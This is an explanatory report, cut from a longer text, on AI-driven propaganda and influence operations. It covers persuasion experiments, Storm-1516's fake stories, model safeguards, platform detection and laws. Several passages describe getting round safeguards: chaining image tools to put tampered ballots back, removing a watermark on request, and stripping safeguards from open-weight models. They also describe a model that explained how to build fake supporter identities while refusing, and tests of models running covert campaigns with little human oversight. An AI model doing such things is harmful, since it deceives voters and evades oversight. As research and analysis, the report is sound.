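| GDI, 2026 | Claims with little or no mainstream coverage | About 70% repeated the claim, with or without a warning |

All five audits started from claims the researchers already considered false or contested, so none measures how often people meet propaganda in everyday use. Google told NPR that such questions are rare. In more general tests, *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) found that four assistants mostly cited highly credible sources, though assistants that searched more widely also found more unreliable ones.

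### How much of the source survives

An answer can repeat a claim without misleading readers if it makes the source's weakness clear. GDI asked whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which it had not. Claude attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and said it could find no independent confirmation. Mistral answered yes and cited the ministry without any warning. When GDI repeated the question, Mistral's answers ranged from stating the capture as fact to finding no evidence of it, so two people could come away with opposite beliefs.

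AI answers often fail to tell readers that a source is under sanctions or spreads disinformation. In the Demos audit, 30.9 per cent of answers discussed the subject without mentioning that the source was under sanctions. Of the 30 answers in which Alyukov and colleagues found a Pravda link that did not support the false claim, only one identified the site as a source of disinformation. About a third presented it as one side of "conflicting reports", which treats a propaganda site as if it were as credible as a newspaper.

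A warning can also come too late in an answer. NPR asked Meta AI whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers treated in France had stayed there illegally. Meta AI attributed the claim to the French magazine *Le Point*, which had never reported it. The real source was a video that imitated the magazine. Meta AI didn't mention until the sixth paragraph that it had found no official confirmation, and it repeated this at the end.

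## How far do these methods change what people think?

In a single conversation, a chatbot can move someone's opinion by about 13 points on a 100-point scale, more than skilled human persuaders managed in the same experiments. Most of that shift fades within months. The effect also depends on the person agreeing to talk. When researchers had a chatbot slip arguments into everyday use, opinions hardly moved. Influence operations can change what people discuss online, but there is little evidence that they change many minds.

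Most of these findings concern chatbots that argue a case. Fake crowds and invented experts might have larger or smaller effects, which nobody has measured in the same way on a real platform.

### Chatbots against debaters and fundraisers

The strongest results come from the four experiments in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, which included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or an AI model without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. Conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about a non-political topic.

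Hackenburg and colleagues tried hard to give the human persuaders a fair chance. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Another group was the best performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants.

| Persuader | Average shift compared with the control group (points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
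| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in the tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | About 13 |

None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI average. Among participants who initially opposed a policy, 48 per cent supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a person, depending on the group.

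Much of the advantage seems to come from speed. The AI models' replies averaged 294 words and began almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the models to human length and speed, the models did no better than the coached debaters. An agent writing short posts on social media may therefore lose much of its advantage over a skilled person, although it would still be far cheaper.

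The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Talking to Claude Opus 4.6 increased the average donation by 21.3 pence compared with the control group. Talking to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the same charity increased it by 6.6 pence. The AI was more than three times as effective, but the ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The canvassers also had to communicate by text, without their voice and presence. Moreover, giving away part of an unexpected pound is easier than changing a vote.

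In September 2026, the researchers contacted the participants again. Among the 2,782 people from the first three experiments who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 over five to ten months. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The researchers detected no effect on a new donation decision after about four and a half months. Even so, a wish to please the researchers would not easily explain a 1.9-point shift so long after one short chat.

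### Eight weeks of hidden argument

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports an experiment closer to everyday life. The researchers randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot. The third did too, but then had one openly persuasive conversation.

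Eight weeks of hidden argument moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a question with two possible answers, those shifts are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points.

The most likely explanation is that the chatbot had few chances to make its hidden arguments. Someone who uses a chatbot for recipes and spreadsheets may never mention economic policy. If one user in ten discussed the policy, and those users moved as far as people in the open conversation, the average for the whole group would be 0.036 standard deviations, almost exactly the observed figure. But the policy may also have come up with most users, with the chatbot persuading few of them. The average alone can't show which explanation is right. If the first is, hidden persuasion would be more effective on subjects people often ask about, such as their health.

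Timing may also have contributed, because the open conversation came after the eight weeks, so its effect probably had less time to fade. Openness itself probably doesn't explain the result. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that disclosing a chatbot's persuasive intent made it less persuasive. In *Just the Facts* (2026), which tested conversations about conspiracy theories, telling people that the AI would try to persuade them made no detectable difference, and their belief in the theory still fell by 9.1 points.

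Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into a persuasive conversation. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, also note that most research on AI persuasion relies on enforced exposure. This is a good reason not to apply the 21-point result to ordinary chatbot use. The objection is weaker for agents on a public forum, which can look for threads where people are already discussing the subject.

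The 1-point estimate is also imprecise. If the three groups were about equal in size, each had roughly 1,050 people, and a simple comparison of two groups would have a margin of error of about 0.09 standard deviations. Adjusting for people's earlier opinions would narrow this margin, but the true effect could still be zero or more than twice the estimate. Either way, it would be far smaller than the effect of the open conversation.

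### Getting people to listen

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) divides persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and then accepting it. Experiments that pay people to read or chat mostly measure the second step. In two such experiments with 19,145 people, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) found that leading models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements (*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*).

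The cost of reaching people removes much of that advantage. Simon (2026) argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* that being persuasive is easier than getting someone's attention, and that changing a view they already hold is harder still. He cites an estimate from the 2025 study that a chatbot campaign would cost between $48 and $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional methods. That saving is useful to a campaign, but it is much smaller than the fall in the cost of writing the messages.

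The American midterm elections of 2026 provided some evidence from real campaigns. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites a CBS News report, *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, on a campaign that used a chatbot to text voters. Only 1.7 per cent of the targeted voters replied, and between 10 and 20 per cent of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more.

Tadepalli also argues that AI persuasion should have shown up in the election results. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, about 90 per cent of it by Republicans, yet the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. This is weaker evidence than the reply rate, because the advertisements didn't involve conversation with voters and the Republicans might have done even worse without them.

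### How far the known operations spread

Investigators usually can't survey the people who saw an influence operation's posts, so they look at how far the posts spread. Many use the Breakout Scale, which the researcher Ben Nimmo published in 2020. It has six categories, illustrated here with the rumour about lead in Marlow Falls.

| Category | How far the operation has spread | What this could mean for the rumour |
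|---|---|---|
| 1 | One community on one platform | Only members of the town's forum discuss it |
| 2 | Several communities on one platform, or one community on several platforms | Parents' and gardeners' groups on Facebook share it |
| 3 | Several communities on several platforms | Different groups share it on Facebook, X and TikTok |
| 4 | Mainstream media | A national newspaper reports it |
| 5 | Celebrities or other prominent people | A famous actor repeats it |
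| 6 | A policy response, another concrete action or a call for violence | The council shuts off the water |

Published ratings have tended to be low. According to Tadepalli, none of the five operations in OpenAI's first report on the subject scored above 2. Many operations had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. Social media posts by the International Burke Institute, the supposed think tank that OpenAI linked to Russia, also "earned little reach", according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*.

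A campaign may get a low rating partly because an AI company detected it early and banned its operator before it could grow. The scale also measures how far a campaign spreads, not whether people believe it. If a newspaper reports the water rumour only to refute it, the rumour still reaches category 4. If the rumour convinces every member of the Marlow Falls forum but spreads no further, it stays in category 1, even though it could decide a local vote on the treatment plant.

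Some operations do spread further. Storm-1516 is the Russian group that researchers linked to the fake video about James Talarico. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network Storm-1516 is flooding the West with fake stories* (2026) reports that the American vice-president, JD Vance, repeated one of the group's stories, which would put that story in category 5. In the first quarter of 2026, the group produced fake stories at twice the rate of a year earlier.

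### Changing the subject

Researchers at Clemson University measured how Storm-1516 affects public discussion in a *PNAS* study, *State-sponsored agenda setting*, which covers false stories about the supposed corruption of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy. Two of the researchers, Patrick Warren and Darren Linvill, said in an interview that they followed 11 stories that appeared over about a year and a half (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026, *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*). The stories included claims that Zelenskyy had bought a Bugatti and that his wife had spent a million dollars on Cartier jewellery.

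These details made each story simple to track. Hardly anyone had mentioned Cartier in connection with Zelenskyy before Storm-1516 did, and the jewellery story is difficult to discuss without using the word. The researchers therefore measured the share of posts about Zelenskyy on X that contained such keywords before and after each story appeared. They also examined Google searches.

The keywords were almost absent from posts about Zelenskyy before a story appeared. They occurred in an average of 7.5 per cent of these posts in the first week afterwards and in 1 per cent in the second. The share of posts that a language model classified as associating him with corruption rose from 10 per cent to about 17 per cent in the first week.

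These are large effects on a conversation about one of the world's best-known politicians. But a post mocking the Bugatti story contains the same keyword as a post by someone who believes it, and some of the accounts may have been fake. The rise of about 7 percentage points in talk of corruption is also close to the share of posts that mentioned the false stories. The rise may therefore consist mostly of those posts, with little change in how people otherwise discussed Zelenskyy.

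The 11 stories may not be typical either. Linvill described them as very well documented, and researchers are less likely to document a story that nobody shares. The results also cannot show how much AI contributed, because Storm-1516 relies heavily on influencers to spread its stories.

Linvill argues that the group is trying to change the conversation rather than people's beliefs, and that this can be just as powerful because politicians may mistake what people are discussing for what they believe. That is plausible. A councillor in Marlow Falls who sees a week of posts about lead might order expensive new tests even if few residents believe the rumour. But the Clemson researchers measured the discussion, not whether any politician acted on it.

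### Can small effects still matter?

Renée DiResta (2026), who studies influence operations, argues in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* that AI can increase both the quantity and the quality of foreign influence campaigns, but that it remains unclear whether they sway public opinion. The evidence on output is much more direct, since investigators can count articles and accounts. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, studied a Russia-linked site before and after it adopted AI. The site published more, and readers in a survey experiment found the newer articles about as persuasive as the older ones.

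The lack of proof that these operations influence people is only weak evidence that they fail. To detect a shift of one percentage point, researchers would need to know who saw the posts and compare those people with similar people who didn't, and they can rarely do either. People who think the danger is real argue that even a small or undetected effect could matter.

Even a small effect could matter in a very close election. Suppose a campaign's chatbot texts a million voters and 1.7 per cent reply, as in the midterms. If it persuades one in twenty of those 17,000 people to switch from the other candidate, a rate invented for this example, the campaign gains 850 votes and its rival loses 850, which changes the margin by 1,700. If only a seventh of the effect lasts until election day, as happened over several months in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the campaign gains about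 120 votes. That would rarely decide a race, and a rival with its own chatbot could cancel it out. Nobody has shown that a covert AI campaign changed the outcome of an election.

Repetition might make up for small effects. In the experiment with Instagram-style posts, people were far more likely to judge an obscure statement true if they had read it earlier in the session. The eight-week chatbot experiment gives some reason to doubt that repetition strengthens political arguments in the same way, but it is a poor test of this if the subject seldom came up. Hackenburg and colleagues recommend testing whether repeated conversations sustain or increase the effect.

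Repeated attempts can also help an operator even if no one sees the message twice. City Desk's *A Russian fake news ring was struggling. Then it targeted USAID* (2025) describes Russian disinformation as a "numbers game", in which a single successful video can justify a hundred attempts. An average across all the videos would hide that success. There is reasonable evidence that this approach can win attention, since a few Storm-1516 stories have reached very large audiences, but much less evidence that it changes beliefs.

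The hardest claim to test is that fakes make people distrust everything, including the truth. A researcher quoted by City Desk suggests that someone fooled by a video with a news outlet's logo will be more suspicious of that outlet's next video. The Soufan Center's *War on Minds* (2026) describes a wider "crisis of authenticity and trust", but does not measure how much of it AI has caused.

Some experimental evidence suggests that creating doubt is easier than creating conviction. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, researchers told a chatbot either to strengthen or to weaken participants' views on subjects such as housing and immigration. The conversations made people less confident in their views for up to 21 days, and never detectably strengthened those views. Losing confidence in an opinion can be a sensible response to a good counterargument, and it is different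 from losing trust in newspapers or elections.

Warnings about propaganda may also cause distrust. Wilde (2024) argues that exaggerated fear of foreign influence could damage trust in institutions as much as the propaganda does. If trust falls after a widely publicised campaign, researchers can't tell from a survey whether people are reacting to the fakes or to news coverage of them. They could separate the two by randomly assigning people to see the fakes, only the warnings, or neither, then measuring how much each group trusts genuine reporting.

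## What can reduce the harm?

Developers can train a model to refuse most requests for propaganda, but anyone with their own copy of the model can undo the training. Platforms can remove fake accounts no matter what software wrote their posts, though outsiders can rarely check how many the platforms miss. Telling readers that a message came from AI doesn't seem to make it less persuasive. European and American laws now cover some of these techniques, but are hard to apply to an anonymous political campaign run from abroad.

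### Training a model not to write propaganda

A written instruction is the easiest safeguard to add, but telling GPT-4o not to produce propaganda made no real difference in tests by Jose and colleagues. Further training worked much better on Llama 3.1. The researchers prepared about 1,000 pairs of articles, each pair covering the same thesis once as propaganda and once in a more neutral style, and compared three ways of training the model on them. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to imitate the neutral articles, direct preference optimisation (DPO) teaches it to prefer them to the propaganda, and odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) combines the two. The researchers then asked each version for propaganda on 250 new subjects.

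| Further training | Articles classified as propaganda | Propaganda techniques per article |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 24.1 |
| DPO | 28% | 5.3 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 14% | 5.7 |
| ORPO | 10% | 1.8 |

The 10 per cent may be an overestimate, because the researchers' classifier also flagged 14.4 per cent of the articles that the original Llama wrote when nobody had asked for propaganda. Two people who read 50 of the ORPO version's articles without knowing their source judged at most one to be propaganda.

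However, the techniques in the table concern emotional style and don't include authority cues or appeals to consensus. A calm article attributing a false lead reading to Dr Varga, the invented toxicologist, might contain none of the listed techniques. Training a model to avoid emotional language could also make it worse at writing a speech for an honest campaign.

The training is also easy to reverse. Llama is an open-weight model, so anyone can download the numbers that determine its behaviour and change them. Jose and colleagues ran their version on a single A100 processor, which anyone can rent, and someone else could presumably train the model back at a similar cost. The Iranian and Chinese agent campaigns that the *New York Times* described in September 2026 ran on freely available models, mostly with the safeguards turned off.

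### Testing whether a model could run a campaign

A company can also measure, before release, how much of an influence operation a model could carry out by itself. Anthropic introduced such a test in its April 2026 system card (a published safety report) for Claude Mythos Preview. The model had tools for using a simulated social media platform, where it faced moderation and opposing messages. In one scenario, a user told the model to discourage people from voting for a particular candidate, and in the other, its task was to inflame social and political divisions.

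Anthropic first tested a version with reduced safety training, to see what the model could do if it didn't refuse. It met 59.5 per cent of the 70 criteria for the first scenario and 42.1 per cent for the second. Anthropic concluded that this version still needed substantial human direction, especially to manage a network of personas, and outside evaluators reached a similar view. The fully trained model met almost none of the criteria because it generally refused to begin.

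Later models have made the first part of that conclusion less certain. To reach Tier 2, Anthropic's more serious threshold, a model must be able to run a deceptive operation from start to finish with less than 10 per cent human oversight. It must also be able to build trust with its targets and change their beliefs over a long period without their noticing. In July 2026, Anthropic judged that a version of Claude Opus 5 without safety training was far from able to run an operation autonomously. In September, it called the result for Claude Mythos 5.1 inconclusive.

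| Model, with reduced safety training | Discouraging voters (out of 32) | Inflaming divisions (out of 32) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 18.5 | 22.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 23.5 | 26.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 29.5 | 28.5 |

These scores come from a newer version of the test, so they can't be compared with the April percentages. The model has to open or acquire accounts, run a campaign lasting several simulated weeks and recover when the platform bans it. Anthropic gives two reasons to doubt the Mythos 5.1 result. The scores are so close to the maximum that the test no longer distinguishes between strong models, and the targets were Claude simulations, not real people.

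The second reason is good, given how little opinions moved in the eight-week experiment with a covert chatbot. The first is less reassuring, because once a model reaches the top of the scale, the test can't measure how much further its ability extends. The test therefore can't rule out that the model has crossed the threshold.

Refusals are easier to observe, but both scenarios blatantly violated Anthropic's rules, and real operators often ask for something that looks more ordinary. The Kenyan user described earlier just asked for batches of 50 political posts. A model can also provide some help while refusing. When a user repeatedly reframed a request for a list of supporters with invented identities, Mythos 5.1 kept declining but described in prose how someone could construct one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released later in September, reports that this model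 handled longer conversations about influence operations less well than its predecessor.

AI companies also watch for misuse after they release a model. Anthropic bans people who run influence campaigns, and shares information with authorities and other companies when it considers this appropriate. Monitoring can expose a whole network, but it requires the company to inspect what some customers write, and it doesn't necessarily end a campaign. ChatGPT refused to plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, but the operators carried it out anyway.

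### Safeguards before an election

Tests around the American midterm elections of November 2026 suggest that AI companies had done much more about false text than about false images. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), by ISD, a research organisation that studies extremism and disinformation, tested six leading models. None affirmed misleading claims about the election more than 4 per cent of the time.

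The Brennan Center for Justice, an American legal institute, reached a similar result for text. Its researchers presented six chatbots with false claims from election deniers' social media feeds. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that all six declined to endorse the claims, even when pressed, but still made factual errors. For example, Claude correctly rejected the idea that someone could rig an election by bribing a single worker, but wrongly added that officials count ballots only when party observers are present.

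The same study found that every image, audio or video tool it tested could make convincing fakes. One was a memo on what looked like federal letterhead, reporting millions of ineligible voters. This kind of fake is a visual authority cue, and may persuade someone who would distrust the same claim in a post. Norden and Harris (2026) stress in *The Second AI Election* how easily people can get around the safeguards of six popular models.

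Some workarounds required no technical skill. When the researchers asked Runway, a video and image generator, for a picture of someone tampering with postal ballots, it replaced the ballots with ordinary mail. They then uploaded the picture to Google's Gemini, which put the ballots back when asked. One version of ChatGPT would make a fake government memo only with a "FICTIONAL/SAMPLE" watermark, but a faster version removed the watermark on request.

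When the researchers repeated their image tests in October, they found real improvement at only one company (Ahmed and Doyle, 2026, *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever to Create Fake Election Images*). That appears to be OpenAI, since ChatGPT now answered requests for fake election images with cartoons. Gemini had stopped putting a visible watermark on its images, and Meta AI produced a fake executive order that it had refused to make in April.

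Generating a cartoon is a sensible compromise because it lets a satirist or teacher illustrate an idea about electoral fraud, and people are unlikely to mistake it for evidence. Consistent rules would also help. According to a response the researchers got from Grok, its list of disallowed activities didn't include election disinformation. But even perfect safeguards at every company would remove only the easiest way to make misleading images, as long as a capable open-weight generator is available.

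### Finding coordination on the platform

A platform can act against a fake crowd without knowing which model wrote its posts. The accounts' collective behavior is better evidence than individual posts, which often break no rule. The platform can link accounts that log in from the same device, were created on the same day or repeatedly promote the same page within minutes of each other.

Relying on a single sign of coordination produces too many false alarms. Suppose a platform has a million accounts, of which 10,000 are fake, and its detector catches 90 per cent of the fake accounts and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the genuine ones. It will flag 9,000 fake accounts and 9,900 genuine ones. If the platform also requires a second sign that is equally accurate and makes unrelated mistakes, it will flag only 99 genuine accounts, but it will catch 8,100 fake ones, 900 fewer than before.

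Members of a trade union who receive the same template on the same evening will post similar words at similar times, and may do so from the same office network. A platform that treats similarity as proof of a swarm of AI-run accounts would remove these members too. A swarm differs in that one operator secretly controls the accounts, so signs of shared control, such as common devices and payments, are more reliable. Outsiders usually can't see these signs and have to trust the platform's judgement.

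X has removed a network of 200,000 accounts, so large-scale action is possible. That number doesn't measure how much harm the removal prevented, because some fake accounts have hardly any readers and operators can buy replacements. Deleting fake votes late is also less effective, because the post keeps the real votes it won while they made it prominent. Giving new or suspicious accounts less weight in the ranking from the start would help, although genuine newcomers would also have less influence.

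Hiding engagement counts is a gentler measure, but the evidence for it is weak. *Can We Fix Social Media?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) compared it with five other changes on a simple social network whose users were simulated by language models, and found that it had only modest effects. The simulation measured polarisation and how unequally attention was shared, but not belief in false claims. Hiding counts may also remove useful information, since people in the experiment by Epstein and colleagues shared a better mix of true and false news when the counts were visible. A platform can also keep ranking posts by hidden likes, so fake votes would still provide their main benefit, a higher ranking.

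Large tests with real users are rare because they are difficult to run. As *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) explains, researchers can build a browser extension that reorders people's feeds, but this takes money, technical skill and willing participants. Or they can work with the platforms, which increasingly restrict access. The paper therefore uses agents to compare possible measures before testing the best ones on people. This is a reasonable way to discard bad ideas, but it can't replace testing on people, because models can differ from them in how readily they follow a crowd.

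### What readers can do with a label

Labelling AI-written text respects readers' right to know, but it doesn't protect them from persuasion. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about public policies. They labelled some messages as written by an expert AI model and others as written by a human policy expert, and left the rest unlabelled. The messages moved support by 9.74 percentage points on average. The labels didn't significantly change this effect, although nearly everyone who saw one believed it.

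One possible explanation is that a good argument is no worse because a machine wrote it. The label also described the AI as an expert, so it may have worked partly as an authority cue. The evidence on warning people that a chatbot intends to persuade them is mixed, and the Reddit experiment provides no evidence on this because none of its accounts disclosed that they were AI.

Readers can't identify a fake crowd from an "AI-generated" label. Five neighbours in Marlow Falls might each use a chatbot to tidy up an honest report about their own tap, while one operator could type five false reports by hand and post them from five accounts. Readers need to know that one operator controls all five accounts, but only the platform can tell them, and it has to detect the operator first.

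Labels also depend on the cooperation of whoever makes the content. If honest publishers label their work and propagandists don't, readers may come to assume that unlabelled content is genuine. Asking a chatbot is not a reliable check either, since most chatbots in the Brennan Center's tests failed to recognise AI-generated images, including ones they had made.

### Checking sources and warning people early

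A citation gives readers something to check, but it is a poor sign of quality. ISD found that the models' citation patterns did not correspond to their accuracy. Readers can learn much more by opening the link and then looking up the organisation on other websites. Looking elsewhere matters most for a site such as the Hanover Institute, which names its sponsor only in small print.

Software could do much of this automatically and show the publisher's owner and age next to each link, but it could not determine whether a new organisation is trustworthy. A strict filter would exclude a genuine residents' group that started a website last month to publish its own water tests.

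Prebunking warns people about a false claim before they encounter it. In 2024, Linegar and colleagues tested AI-assisted warnings on 4,293 registered American voters and found that the warnings reduced belief in specific election rumours for at least a week. *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors* (Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues, 2026) compares warnings written as articles with conversations with a chatbot. Articles are much easier to distribute, but a chatbot can answer a reader's particular doubts if the reader is willing to talk to it.

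A week is long enough to be useful just before a vote. Warning people in advance suits elections because the same rumours about voting machines and ineligible voters return each time. It is less useful against an unexpected accusation, such as the fake video about James Talarico. A warning can also introduce people to a rumour they would never have heard, and they may accept a mistaken warning as readily as a correct one. Among agents, a notice that a claim was false removed most of the belief in it, even though the notice gave no evidence.

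Marlow Falls could avoid some of these problems by publishing its test results in plain language as soon as the treatment plant changes hands, under a heading such as "Is there lead in our tap water?" The page would inform residents without repeating an accusation. It would also give chatbots a reliable source that answers the question, so a planted page would no longer be the only one on the subject.

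### The laws in force

The main laws cover different parts of the problem.

| Law | What it covers | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, prohibited practices | AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques and are likely to cause significant harm | In force since February 2025 |
| EU AI Act, disclosure duties | Telling people that they are dealing with AI, and marking AI-generated content | In force since August 2026, with extra time for older systems to add the marks |
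| US Federal Trade Commission rule on reviews and testimonials | Fake reviews, and fake followers or views bought for commercial purposes | In force since October 2024 |
| California AI Transparency Act | Information about the origin of AI-generated images, and free tools to detect them | In force since August 2026 |

The EU's ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision and leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. That decision must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. Fake residents who persuaded a European town to buy bottled water might not meet the last condition. The case would be much stronger if they persuaded families to switch to a contaminated well. The maximum fine is 35 million euros or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A fine that large gives AI companies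 a strong reason to comply, but it has very little effect on an operator nobody can find.

The disclosure duties have a gap that fake news sites can use. Anyone who publishes AI-generated text to inform the public about a matter of public interest must disclose that AI generated it, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. This exception is sensible for a newspaper whose reporters use AI to draft articles, but an agency that runs dozens of fake newsrooms can also qualify for it by employing an editor.

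The US Federal Trade Commission's rule prohibits businesses from creating, buying or selling reviews by people who don't exist or never used the product, including reviews written by AI. It also prohibits buying or selling fake followers and views when the buyer knows, or should know, that they are fake and uses them to exaggerate their own importance for a commercial purpose. Because the purpose must be commercial, a town council candidate who bought fake followers to win votes probably would not break the rule. Penalties can exceed 50,000 dollars per violation.

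California's law deals with images. The Brennan Center repeated its detection test after the law took effect, and Ahmed reports that the chatbots still failed. This suggests that people who ask a chatbot whether an image is AI-generated, as many would, are still likely to get a wrong answer. It doesn't prove that the law has failed, because the law requires companies to offer a detection tool, not to build one into every chatbot.

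### Free speech, anonymity and honest campaigning

Some critics object that these measures would let governments or companies decide what people may say about politics. A ban on false political claims would require an official to decide what is false, and that official might work for one of the candidates. In 2025, a federal judge struck down a California law against deceptive AI-generated election content because it violated the right to free speech.

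Measures against hidden coordination largely avoid this problem, because a platform doesn't have to judge any claims to find that one operator runs 500 accounts. For example, Chinese operators used fake American accounts to complain about data centres, and removing those accounts would leave real Americans free to make the same complaint. This argument is more convincing for platforms enforcing their own rules than for governments, which could use a law against coordination to harass an opposition movement.

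Anonymity is harder to protect. In 1988, Margaret McIntyre handed out leaflets in Ohio against a proposed school tax, some signed only "Concerned Parents and Tax Payers". Ohio fined her for leaving off her name. In 1995, the US Supreme Court ruled in her favour, reasoning that anonymity can protect unpopular speakers from retaliation. Her plural signature also made the opposition look larger than one person. But a neighbour could see that it was one leaflet, while someone reading posts from 500 accounts has no similar clue that they might come from one source.

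A digital credential could prove that an account belongs to a distinct person without revealing who that person is. A platform could then let people post under any name but count each person's vote only once. However, whoever issues the credentials would have power over everyone who needs one. People without identity documents might be excluded, and others could rent their credentials to someone who operates agents.

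Honest campaigners also use these techniques. A charity may ask supporters to post on the same day, cite a well-known doctor and mention that thousands of people have signed its petition. Someone writing in a second language may rely on AI for every sentence. Banning these techniques or AI-written posts would restrict these people too, so a fairer rule would forbid inventing supporters, endorsements or signatures. It would have little effect on campaigns that are open about who organised them.

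The exiled Iranian opposition is a harder case, because its members have good reasons to hide their identities from the Iranian state. Those reasons could justify using a pseudonym, but not imitating a real activist in conversations with his own contacts, who had no chance to judge whom they were talking to. Enforcement can also be used against dissidents, as when the Chinese operators filed false complaints to get critics' accounts removed. A platform that acts quickly against suspected networks therefore needs an equally quick way for real people to get their accounts back.
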